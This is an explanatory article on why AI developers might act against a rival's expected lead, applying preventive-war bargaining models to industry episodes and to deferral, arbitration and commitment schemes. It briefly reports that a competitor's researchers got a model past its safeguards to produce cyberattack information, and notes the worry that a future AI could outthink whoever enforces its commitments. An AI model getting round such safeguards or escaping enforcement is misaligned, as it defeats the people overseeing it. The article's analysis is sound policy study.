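# How agreements between AI developers could reduce the pressure to act against a rival's expected lead

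## What is preventive action between AI developers?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and Google with its research arm Google DeepMind; in China they include Alibaba and DeepSeek. These developers mostly compete in ordinary ways, such as undercutting prices, copying features and hiring each other's engineers. Sometimes, though, a developer takes preventive action, which means accepting a loss now to stop a rival from gaining a stronger position later. It does this because it expects the rival to be much stronger in a year or two and wants to act while acting still helps.

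The concept comes from the study of war. In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy describes a state that sees an adversary rising, fears that it will later have less bargaining power and face larger demands, and decides that it had better fight now. Levy uses the term only for military force, but he lists other ways a state can forestall its decline, such as arming, finding allies, covert action and economic renewal. AI companies' actions against one another are closer to these alternatives than to war.

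A declining developer is one that expects its position to worsen relative to a rival, called the rising developer. It may be growing quickly and may even be ahead. Preventive-action pressure is how much better acting now looks to the declining developer than waiting, because it expects to be in a weaker position later. In an earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy tied the strength of the motive to how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, and how likely it thinks a later war is.

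### Pre-emption and ordinary competition

Pre-emptive action is a response to a move that the actor thinks is imminent. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models it between two AI companies. Each company's AI system improves the longer the company works on it, with diminishing returns, and the first company to release takes more than half the market. Both would prefer to wait, but each gains by releasing just before the other, so both release too soon.

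For illustration, suppose quality approaches its ceiling at a rate of 1 a year, the companies discount future profits at 10% a year, and the first mover gets 70% of the market. A company with no competitor would work for about 2.4 years and release a model at nine-tenths of its attainable quality. With a competitor, by Qi's formula, it would release one after less than five months, at about a third of that quality.

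The two companies in this model start equal and stay equal, so neither is in decline. Each rushes only because of what it expects the other to do next. Qi finds that a minimum quality standard, set at the right level, removes this rush. But a company that expects to be far behind in two years would be just as worried after its model met the standard.

Preventive action is harder to distinguish from ordinary competition. One test is to ask whether the company would still benefit from the step if it had no reason to expect its rival to pull ahead, but the rival's present products, the contracts, the customers and everything else stayed the same. Suppose a developer stops selling its model to a competitor and loses $10 million in sales. This frees computing capacity worth $7 million and, by the developer's own estimate, avoids $6 million of harm from the competitor's future strength. Without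 the avoided harm, the developer would lose $3 million, so the step is preventive even though the avoided harm is less than half of the total benefit.

Outsiders never see such figures, and motives are often mixed. Levy prefers to treat prevention as one motive among several because he can think of no war for which it was a sufficient cause. For companies, too, it is more useful to ask how much the expected lead influenced a decision than whether the decision was "really" preventive. The best evidence is what people wrote at the time and what the company gave up.

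### The capability lead and who has a stake in it

A capability lead is how far one developer's best AI systems, released or not, are ahead of another's. Unreleased systems count because comparing only public products can be misleading. In a memo to staff on 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over Google's new Gemini 3 model. A comparison of the products on sale that day would have put OpenAI behind, but Altman also wrote that a forthcoming model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, its executives said that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks, according to Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*.

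A lead could also widen once AI does AI research. Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B, and A's better model lets its researchers work 50% faster. A year later, A has done eighteen months' work to B's twelve, so its lead has grown from six months to a year. The lead grows more slowly if A rents the model to B instead of keeping it in-house, or if each further advance is harder to find than the last.

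There is some direct evidence that rivals' models already matter to AI developers as tools. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* reports that when Anthropic blocked xAI from its Claude models in January 2026, xAI cofounder Tony Wu told staff that they would "take a hit on productivity" but would now have to build their own coding products. That is far short of a rival gaining a runaway lead. But Levy argues that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke preventive action when they cross an important threshold, most clearly the acquisition of nuclear weapons, and that shifts that look permanent are more provocative than temporary ones. A model that could do most AI research by itself would be such a threshold, so a developer that expects one has reason to fear falling a few months behind.

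Investors and suppliers have a stake too, and some are also rivals. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed, and its main cloud provider, but also a competitor. Governments are also involved, because they control exports, buy AI systems, and can order a model off the market.

### The possible acts

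The table lists acts roughly in order from the most lawful to the plainly criminal. Their legal status varies by country, and the entries give only the usual one.

| Act | Usual legal position | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up research and trimming safety work | Lawful, apart from specific testing and disclosure duties | The public, if a poorly tested system fails |
| Releasing a model early | Lawful if the model meets local rules | Users first, then the public |
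| Hiring away a rival's researchers | Lawful, within the limits of employment contracts | The rival; the researchers gain |
| Lobbying for restrictions | Lawful | Depends on whether the restriction has merit |
| Suing a rival | Lawful if the claim has a basis | The rival, through cost and delay |
| Asking a government to intervene | Lawful if the information is honest | The rival and its customers, sometimes overnight |
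| Withdrawing access to models or compute | Mostly a matter of contract; competition law sets limits | The rival and its customers; the supplier loses sales |
| Theft and sabotage | Criminal | The rival, and everyone if it retaliates |

The legality of a preventive action is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Cutting a safety test short may be legal, yet it could do more damage than any lawsuit. As Qi points out, California's current law for frontier developers requires disclosures but not quality testing, while the European Union's AI Act requires adversarial evaluation of the largest general-purpose models.

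Lobbying is the hardest act to identify as preventive from outside. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to a US Senate committee in June 2026, accusing Alibaba of illicitly extracting capabilities from Anthropic's models. A company that had suffered such extraction would complain whether or not it feared Alibaba's future strength.

### Four episodes

The clearest preventive motive on record is in the emails between OpenAI's founders. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails, many of which became public through litigation between Musk and Altman. In May 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, Altman told Musk that stopping the development of AI was almost certainly impossible and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. In February 2016, Musk wrote in an email later published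 by OpenAI that DeepMind's chance of success rose every year. Three days later he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". By January 2018 he thought OpenAI was heading for certain failure relative to Google and wanted immediate, dramatic action. He had also offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide of a $1 billion commitment to a non-profit.

Altman's first email would have had little point without the expectation that Google would build advanced AI first. But the founders had other motives too. They fought over equity and control, and in September 2017 two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, admitted that the prospect of financial return had been driving their decisions. They also warned Musk that the structure he wanted could let him become a dictator over advanced AI, which is what all the founders feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might become.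 The parties to a lawsuit helped choose which emails the public saw.

DeepMind may also have acted preventively against OpenAI. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to the whole team "to try to kill it". This is hearsay from a competitor, but OpenAI took it seriously enough to raise each founding employee's salary by $100,000.

Altman's code red of December 2025 is a weaker case of preventive action than its name suggests. He called for a "surge" on ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising and AI agents, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed. Delaying advertising did sacrifice early revenue. But Gemini 3 was already on sale, and Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users, hoped to raise another $100 billion, and had to keep its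 subscriptions growing. The surge would probably have made commercial sense even if nobody had expected Google to pull further ahead.

Accounts differ on whether the code red hurried the release of GPT-5.2. According to iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid ‘Code Red’* (2025), The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the launch forward from later in December to respond to Google. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped but was not the reason for the date. The weeks of customer testing show that the model existed before the code red, but not why OpenAI released it when it did. Simo also said that OpenAI had followed its safety protocols, and nothing in the reporting contradicts her.

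The motives for the access cut-offs of 2025 are more mixed. In June Anthropic withdrew most Claude access from Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," the Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also cited scarce computing capacity. Scarcity alone can lead a developer to limit a rival's access. Around March 2026 Google rationed Meta's use of Gemini because it could not supply all that Meta wanted to buy, according to Huxiu's *AI大厂进入相互设防阶段* (2026).

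In August 2025, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic said OpenAI had breached its terms, which forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. Anthropic also said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The timing makes the cutoff look preventive, but many suppliers would enforce such a term even against a competitor they did not fear.

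The ban Anthropic announced that September on companies more than half owned by Chinese firms comes closest to passing the test. Anthropic wrote in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that such customers could use its models to advance their own AI, partly through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and then compete with American and allied firms. The policy could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Both a future rival and a present cost are therefore documented. Anthropic also argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. This second reason would hold even if Chinese developers had no prospect of catching up.

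OpenAI announced another cut-off in August 2026, saying it would stop supplying the coding tool Cursor and withhold future models from it. Musk's SpaceX, which already owned xAI, had just bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would honour its terms, and Musk had acknowledged in court that xAI used OpenAI's models to generate training data. According to *Access Revoked* (2026), Anthropic, which had blocked xAI in January, pledged more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor on the day of OpenAI's announcement. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic blocked xAI because it feared Musk's future strength. A wish to enforce contracts and earn revenue better explains both of Anthropic's decisions.

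Governments became involved in June 2026, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior US officials that Amazon researchers had got Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks. *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026) also gives this account. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic called the finding a narrow bypass, while White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem.

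There is little evidence that Amazon had a preventive motive. Officials may have asked for its assessment, its security concern was specific, and it had billions invested in the company it was reporting on. The speed of the result matters more than Amazon's motive. A leading model became unavailable worldwide within days of its launch, after a competitor's warning, and other developers may conclude that such a warning can quickly stop a rival's model.

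Three procedures might lower the pressure to act in these ways. In an agreed deferral, developers promise one another to postpone a step, as those calling for a slowdown in 2026 have asked, or one developer promises to yield to the leading project. In arbitration, developers agree in advance to accept a third party's decision on disputes, such as whether a new model has crossed an agreed line. In a credible commitment, a developer that may pull ahead promises now to treat those behind it tolerably well, and makes that promise hard to undo later.

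## Why would a developer act now rather than wait?

Suppose a developer is ahead today and expects a rival to overtake it next year. It could hold the rival back with lawsuits, lobbying and a rushed release, and the rival would spend heavily to resist. Both would do better if the rival paid the first developer to wait, because they could share the money that the fight would have used up. An explanation of preventive action therefore has to show both what the developer gains from it and why the two do not make this deal.

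The political scientist James Fearon raised the same puzzle about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting harms both sides, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to it. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might miss that settlement. They may conceal their strength or resolve and have reason to bluff, and hidden AI progress would make this problem worse. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to fighting but the deal fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it.

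Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it has reason to offer concessions. It can make some now, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to continue. The declining state expects this, and in Fearon's account it fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it thinks the other side will attack. In 1914, for example, Russian leaders might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary and Germany that a stronger Russia would not push too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims that this problem made Berlin more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

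This problem can arise even if nobody is greedy or mistaken. The states in Fearon's account understand each other's motives perfectly. Even if the heads of two AI companies trusted each other's character, the problem would remain, because it comes from what the stronger company will be able to demand later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition under which such bargaining fails. Two parties share a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to a future division of it, but either can lock in an expected share by using force, which destroys some of the benefits. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after subtracting what each party could secure by force. For very patient states, Powell reduces this to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in the declining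 state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the benefits that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, a fall of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. A slower decline of the same total size need not, because the rising state can compensate the declining state for each small step as it happens.

### A two-period example

Imagine that leadership in AI is worth 1 in each of two periods, counting both profit and influence. Either developer can start a contest, meaning an all-out attempt to shut the other out. The declining developer would win a contest today with probability p, and the winner would keep everything in both periods. Starting one costs c. Benefits in the next period count for only δ times as much as benefits today. Acting now is therefore worth

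p(1 + δ) − c.

If the developer waits, it gets s today, which is the most its rival can give it or leave it with. By the next period its chance of winning a contest has dropped by Δ, the expected shift. The rival then offers just enough to make a contest not worth starting, which is p − Δ − c. Waiting is therefore worth

s + δ(p − Δ − c).

Comparing the two, the developer acts if

δΔ > s − p + c(1 − δ).

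These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer. Suppose p = 0.7, δ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, and the rival hands over everything it has today, so s = 1. The developer then acts if it expects to lose more than about 0.34. If it expects to lose 0.5, acting is worth 1.23 and waiting is worth 1.09. The difference, 0.14, is the preventive-action pressure that remains despite the rival's concession.

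Setting s = 1 is very generous, because rival companies do not usually pay each other to wait. If the rival can transfer nothing and the developer just keeps its present share of 0.7, the threshold falls from 0.34 to about 0.01, so almost any expected decline is a reason to act.

Doubling the cost of a contest, c, to 0.2 lowers the pressure only from 0.14 to 0.13. A higher cost makes acting today less attractive, but it also weakens the developer's threat to act later, so the rival can offer the developer less. This suggests that a penalty for obstructing rivals would do little to reduce the pressure if it were the same in both periods. Raising the cost to 0.25 today while leaving it at 0.1 later would be enough to make the developer wait.

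A two-period model also understates how bad a permanent loss would be. Fearon's own model has no last period. With the same numbers, his condition gives a threshold of about 0.03 instead of 0.34, because one period of generosity has to make up for a permanent loss.

The example also leaves out the cost of keeping up. Powell notes that a state able to deter an enemy may still attack if deterring it forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. A developer that has to match a rival's spending on computing capacity every year could reason similarly, even if it expected to keep up.

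### What each procedure changes

The table applies some changes to the example one at a time. The expected shift is 0.5 unless stated otherwise. A floor is a minimum share guaranteed to a developer that falls behind.

| Change to the example | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 1.09 | Act |
| The rival transfers nothing today (s = 0.7) | 1.23 | 0.79 | Act |
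| The expected shift falls to 0.3 | 1.23 | 1.27 | Wait |
| A floor of 0.4, fully trusted | 1.23 | 1.36 | Wait |
| A floor of 0.4, trusted with probability 0.4 | 1.23 | 1.20 | Act |

Agreeing to postpone a step that would have widened the lead reduces Δ, so the declining developer has less to fear from the next period. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities for much the same reason, although his subject is conflict between people and AI systems. But the pressure to act now will return if the same shift is still coming when the deferral ends.

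Arbitration works by changing beliefs, including beliefs about Δ. Suppose the declining developer thinks there is a 70% chance that it will lose 0.5 and a 30% chance that it will lose only 0.1. Its expected loss is 0.38, so it acts. If a trusted third party established that the loss would be only 0.1, that would prevent a pointless contest. But if the loss would be 0.5, an honest finding would only make the developer more certain that it should act.

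An arbitrator can also change what a developer believes about breach. Powell compares the problem to a contract dispute. Both parties save money by going to binding arbitration instead of court, as long as each has about the same chance of winning either way. Arbitration has little benefit if the loser can ignore the decision.

Whether a credible commitment removes the declining developer's incentive to act depends on how high a floor its rival promises and how much the developer trusts that promise. In the example, a floor of 0.4 is enough only if the developer thinks there is at least a 52% chance that its rival will honour it. The required chance rises to 78% for a floor of 0.3 and falls to 31% for a floor of 0.6. If the floor is below about 0.26, even complete trust isn't enough. A higher floor is also more tempting to break, so the rival should not necessarily promise as much as possible.

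A weak deferral and a doubtful promise could together lead a developer to wait, even if neither would alone. If a deferral reduced the expected shift only from 0.5 to 0.4, the developer would still act. But the developer would then need only 28% trust in a promised floor of 0.4 to wait, instead of 52%.

All of this depends heavily on what the rival can give today, because promises about the future are much more useful when the rival can also transfer something now. If it transfers nothing, even a fully trusted floor of 0.4 is not enough to make the developer wait. The floor would have to be about 0.59, not far below the developer's present share.

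### Sharing the sources of strength

A payment today doesn't stop the rival from becoming stronger later, but having the rival give away part of what makes it strong might. Fearon mentions this possibility and points to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too.

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) turned the idea into a formal model. His starting point is equivalent to the two-period example with s = 1 and gives the same threshold of 0.34. He then lets the two states bargain over the resources that decide who would win a war, as well as over territory. With this change, war never happens in equilibrium, however large the coming shift would otherwise have been. The rising state gives up enough of its future strength that it will have no reason to break the deal.

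Chadefaux's examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain had the largest navy after the First World War, but the United States was building quickly and had the stronger economy. The treaty limited the navies of five powers, which meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

The nearest equivalents for an AI developer are computing capacity and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are easy to copy and computing capacity is easy to divide. Companies already rent computing capacity to competitors, as Amazon does to Anthropic. A rising developer that shared either would reduce Δ directly, so the declining developer would have less need to trust a promise about next year.

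Chadefaux also explains that such bargains can fail because knowledge, experience and morale are hard to hand over. He thinks this problem is less serious than it looks, because these strengths matter mainly in combination with material ones. That is partly true of AI, since even the best researchers need computing capacity to train a large model. But a developer with a much better training method could keep its lead even after giving up a lot of hardware.

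Indivisible assets are a bigger obstacle. A state cannot hand over half of its first nuclear weapon, so it may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure the other side and one so large that it endangers itself. The weights of a model that could do most AI research by itself might also be indivisible. Powell's analysis is somewhat reassuring, because he shows that if fighting destroys a fixed share of the benefits, a jump in power can cause a war only if it is large compared with that share.

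Another difficulty arises when the same asset produces both profit and power. Chadefaux shows that war can then return if the two sides value the future differently, and suggests that the most dangerous pairing is an impatient rising state with a patient declining one. AI developers seem close to this case because the chips that serve their customers can also train their next model, so a developer that gave them up would lose both income and power. A young company that needs revenue to satisfy its investors might refuse, even if sharing would make it safer in the long run. Giving up chips would also weaken it against all its other competitors.

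### Are companies enough like states?

The standard models of war may not always hold, even for states. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that these models predict rising states will keep the peace while they grow, but cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that fought anyway. So a developer that expects to pull ahead is not necessarily harmless in the meantime.

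Fearon's commitment problem arises because nobody can make states keep their agreements. Two companies in the same country, however, can sign a contract that fixes royalties or access to a model for ten years, and a court can award damages if one of them breaks it. When a contract can describe what the declining developer needs, the commitment problem should be much milder than it is between states.

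Enforceable contracts would not entirely remove the pressure to act against a rival's expected lead. Economists study a similar difficulty between firms, called the hold-up problem, in which a company invests too little because someone else may later decide how to divide the gains. Powell (2004) found that the mechanism behind preventive war also explains coups, civil wars and the way politicians lock in policies before they lose office. Politicians do this even in countries with working courts. A contract between AI developers would also have to cover systems that nobody has built yet, so the developers could easily disagree about what it required.

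A very large lead might also make courts less able to enforce an agreement. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not misuse powerful AI. They warn that sums that look huge today might seem trivial after an AI-driven economic boom. Damages for breach of contract could become trivial in the same way. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) raises a related worry about bargains between humans and AI systems, where a commitment has to bind a party that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. These limits are serious if one company gets far ahead of everyone, including its own government, but they matter much less for a lead of six months.

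Companies, unlike states, can also buy shares in each other. Suppose the declining developer received shares in its rival in return for waiting, and would forfeit them if it acted. In the example, a stake of about 26% would be enough to make waiting worthwhile even if the rival later took the whole market. Shares that the developer already owned would be less effective, because they would also pay out if it started a contest and lost. Amazon warned officials about Claude Fable 5 while it was Anthropic's largest investor, so a large stake does not rule out steps that hurt the other company.

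A merger would remove the problem between two developers, if competition authorities allowed it. But the people who run a company may not want what is best for its owners. Powell describes a government that prefers war to a better settlement because fighting improves its chances of staying in power. A chief executive who expects to be fired for falling behind has a similar reason to gamble, even though an investor with shares in both companies would lose from the gamble whoever won.

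The models also assume that the result of a war is permanent, which is rarely true of commercial contests. When Anthropic blocked xAI from Claude, xAI's cofounder expected lower productivity and then began building a replacement. Suppose the result of a contest lasts into the next period only with some probability, and otherwise the two developers return to bargaining with the strengths they would have had anyway. In the example with s = 1 and an expected shift of 0.5, the developer should act only if that probability is above 74%. If the rival transfers nothing today, the threshold falls to 19%. Since real rivals seldom offer much, acting can look worthwhile even when the effects may not last.

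The acts available to a developer therefore matter. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examines twelve shifts in power between 1860 and 1945 and argues that the declining state's military strategy determines whether war follows. War is likely if that state plans a campaign of manoeuvre, but the shift passes peacefully if it would have to fight a war of attrition. Most lawsuits between companies are more like wars of attrition. Persuading a government to order a rival's model off the market is much quicker, as the Fable 5 episode showed, so it is probably more tempting to a developer in decline.

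Finally, the lead may not last. If the declining developer expected to catch up halfway through the next period, its average loss would be 0.25 instead of 0.5, and with s = 1 it would wait. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts ordinary competition, in which firms keep roughly proportional positions, with AI races, in which the winner might take everything, but adds that even a decisive lead may be temporary.

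Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes the opposite extreme, in which whoever comes second gets almost nothing. In his model, even the risk of a global catastrophe does not slow the race, because a developer that waited and lost would suffer the catastrophe too. Sharing the prize does help, for the same reason that a floor does. But these conclusions depend on how much a winner would take, and informed people disagree widely about that. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks a country that alone built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over all others. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10%. The chance should be lower still for a company, since it would also have to escape its own government's control.

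## How would an agreed deferral work?

An agreed deferral can take two forms. In a joint deferral, developers all postpone the same step, such as training a larger model, which is meant to keep a lead from growing for a while. In a deferral to the leader, a developer that has fallen behind stops competing with the project in front. This leaves the lead in place but is meant to make it less dangerous, because a leader with nobody chasing it can slow down without being overtaken.

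### Coordinated pausing

The most developed plan for joint deferral is the coordinated pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, summarises its steps:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
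4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to mitigate it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

The third step makes this a joint deferral, and its effect depends on how "similar" is defined. The leading developer's model will probably be the first to fail. If a follower six months behind has no similar model, it can keep working and catch up while the leader waits. That would reassure the follower, but it would also give the leader a reason to test less rigorously. If "similar" instead covers every model above a certain size, everyone stops and the lead stays roughly the same.

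A pause that covers only public release would do little, because the developer could still use the model for its own research or sell it privately to a few clients. Its lead would then keep growing without outsiders seeing it.

Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme. In the weakest, each developer, under public pressure, decides for itself whether to pause. In a stronger version, the developers sign an agreement with one another. Alternatively, each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead adds that Congress could require developers to stop when a model crosses specified thresholds, but thinks this is unlikely in the near term.

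Public pressure alone failed to produce a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for developers to stop training for six months. The call attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks none could be confident that the others would follow. A shared auditor would increase that confidence, provided developers could not switch to a more lenient one. A legal duty would also bind domestic developers that refused to sign an agreement. Competition law treats these approaches very differently.

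### Agreeing on uses before deployment

Developers or governments could instead let development continue and agree on terms for deployment. Suppose a state learns that a rival will probably be able to deploy very advanced AI within two years. The state could accept this, threaten the rival, or negotiate. An agreement might forbid deployment until the rival had shown that its system was safe, and then limit what the system could be used for. Both sides might readily accept medical research, but fundamental physics would be harder to agree on because it could lead to new weapons as well as new sources of energy.

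Such an agreement directly addresses the declining side's fear of what its rival will do with the lead. But the commitment problem remains, because the rising side gets stronger during the talks and may later be able to ignore the limits. The agreement also needs to define deployment broadly. Otherwise, a developer could use its new model for AI research during the talks, which could increase its lead.

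### Choosing the terms

The parties to a joint deferral have at least five things to settle.

| Term | Options | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, the observable event that starts the obligation | A date, a test result or an incident | A developer that controls the test can choose when everyone stops |
| Covered activities | Training, internal use, release, building data centres | Whoever gains most from the uncovered activities pulls ahead |
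| Length | A fixed period, or until the parties meet a safety condition | If restarting needs everyone's consent, a follower can hold back the leader indefinitely |
| Safety work | Exempt, limited or shared | Some safety research also makes the next model more capable |
| Restart order | All at once, staggered, or with limits on the first training run | The developer with the most chips pulls ahead immediately |

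Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have 100,000 chips each. Training the next model requires 1.2 million chip-months, or a year on either developer's current chips. But in six months Birch will open a data centre that doubles its chips. If both start training now, Birch will finish in nine months and Alder in twelve.

Alder, the declining developer, proposes that both developers stop training for six months if either's current model passes a test of whether it can do AI research unaided. Birch agrees, and one of the models passes the test the same day.

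| What they agree | Birch finishes | Alder finishes | Birch's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 9 | Month 12 | 3 months |
| Both stop training, but construction continues | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Both stop training and construction | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |
| Construction continues, but Alder restarts three months before Birch | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |
| Construction continues, but each may use only 100,000 chips for the next model | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |

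If the deferral covers only training, it doubles the lead Alder was worried about, because Birch's new data centre is ready when training restarts. If construction stops too, Birch still gets its original three-month lead, but six months later. Only the limit on chips removes the lead, and Birch would probably want something in return for leaving half its chips out of the training run.

An exemption for safety work could make things worse for Alder. Suppose construction continues and Birch uses its idle chips for exempt research, which happens to reveal a way to train the next model with a quarter less computing. Birch would then finish halfway through month 11, seven and a half months ahead of Alder. Requiring both developers to share the results of exempt research would be better than banning it, since time for safety research is one of the main reasons to stop.

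### When the deferral ends

A deferral only postpones the expected shift unless the restart terms deal with it. In the earlier two-period example, acting was worth 1.23 to the declining developer and waiting was worth 1.09. If one period of deferral is added before those two periods, the developer's position does not worsen during it, so the developer prefers to wait even if it keeps only its present share of 0.7. But it gains only c(1 − δ), or 0.01, from waiting, because the loss c from a contest comes one period later. When the deferral ends, acting is again worth 1.23 and waiting 1.09, so the developer acts.

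The deferral is still useful if the parties use the time well, for example by negotiating a floor or learning that the shift will be smaller than the declining developer feared. Without such a plan, both sides know from the fixed expiry date when to expect trouble, and each may spend the deferral preparing for it.

### Gan's model of three competing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), examines how much a longer slowdown could achieve. Its model compares three labs that race with three labs under a common rule during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

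Each of the three labs chooses what share of its computing capacity to spend on capability research and keeps to that share throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The risk of a catastrophe rises with the models' capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, half of the industry's value goes to one winner and the labs share the other half. Arriving a year earlier multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a given rival by about 2.5.

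A racing lab that considers a month's delay counts only its own third of the danger. It also gives up a month of discounted profit and some of its chance at the prize. Gan shows that it will accept the delay only if this reduces the industry's cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up over the whole period) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start changes the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If a common rule delays every lab equally, no lab's odds change, and the labs together should accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

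| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab restrains itself | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
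| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption. Gan took it and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing capacity on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The direction of the result also depends on safety research making later models safer. Otherwise, delay would only expose the labs to danger for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

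For preventive action, Gan's most important assumption is that the three labs are identical. None of them is in decline, and the common rule never expires. Gan's results are a good argument that developers who share a large risk would gain from slowing down together, and that one developer slowing down alone would achieve much less. But a rule that delays unequal developers by the same amount would leave the follower just as far behind.

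### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The best-known promise to defer to a leading developer is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

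This trigger depends on a forecast. If a project has a 4% chance of success each month, its chance over two years is 62%, and OpenAI should step aside. If the monthly chance is 2%, the two-year chance is 38%, and OpenAI should keep competing. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much, and OpenAI named nobody to decide between them.

OpenAI's charter also did not define "value-aligned". OpenAI's founders distrusted the head of DeepMind, the rival they most wanted to beat, so DeepMind might never have qualified. The charter also did not specify what to do if two projects were equally close to AGI, or how much help "assisting" involved.

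The promise also requires nothing from the leader. A developer that stops competing gives up most of its bargaining strength, so by the reasoning of the two-period example it should want a guaranteed floor first. A non-profit that cared only about the outcome might not need one, but investors would probably want one. If other developers made similar promises, each would also have a reason to race to reach the position at which the others would yield to it.

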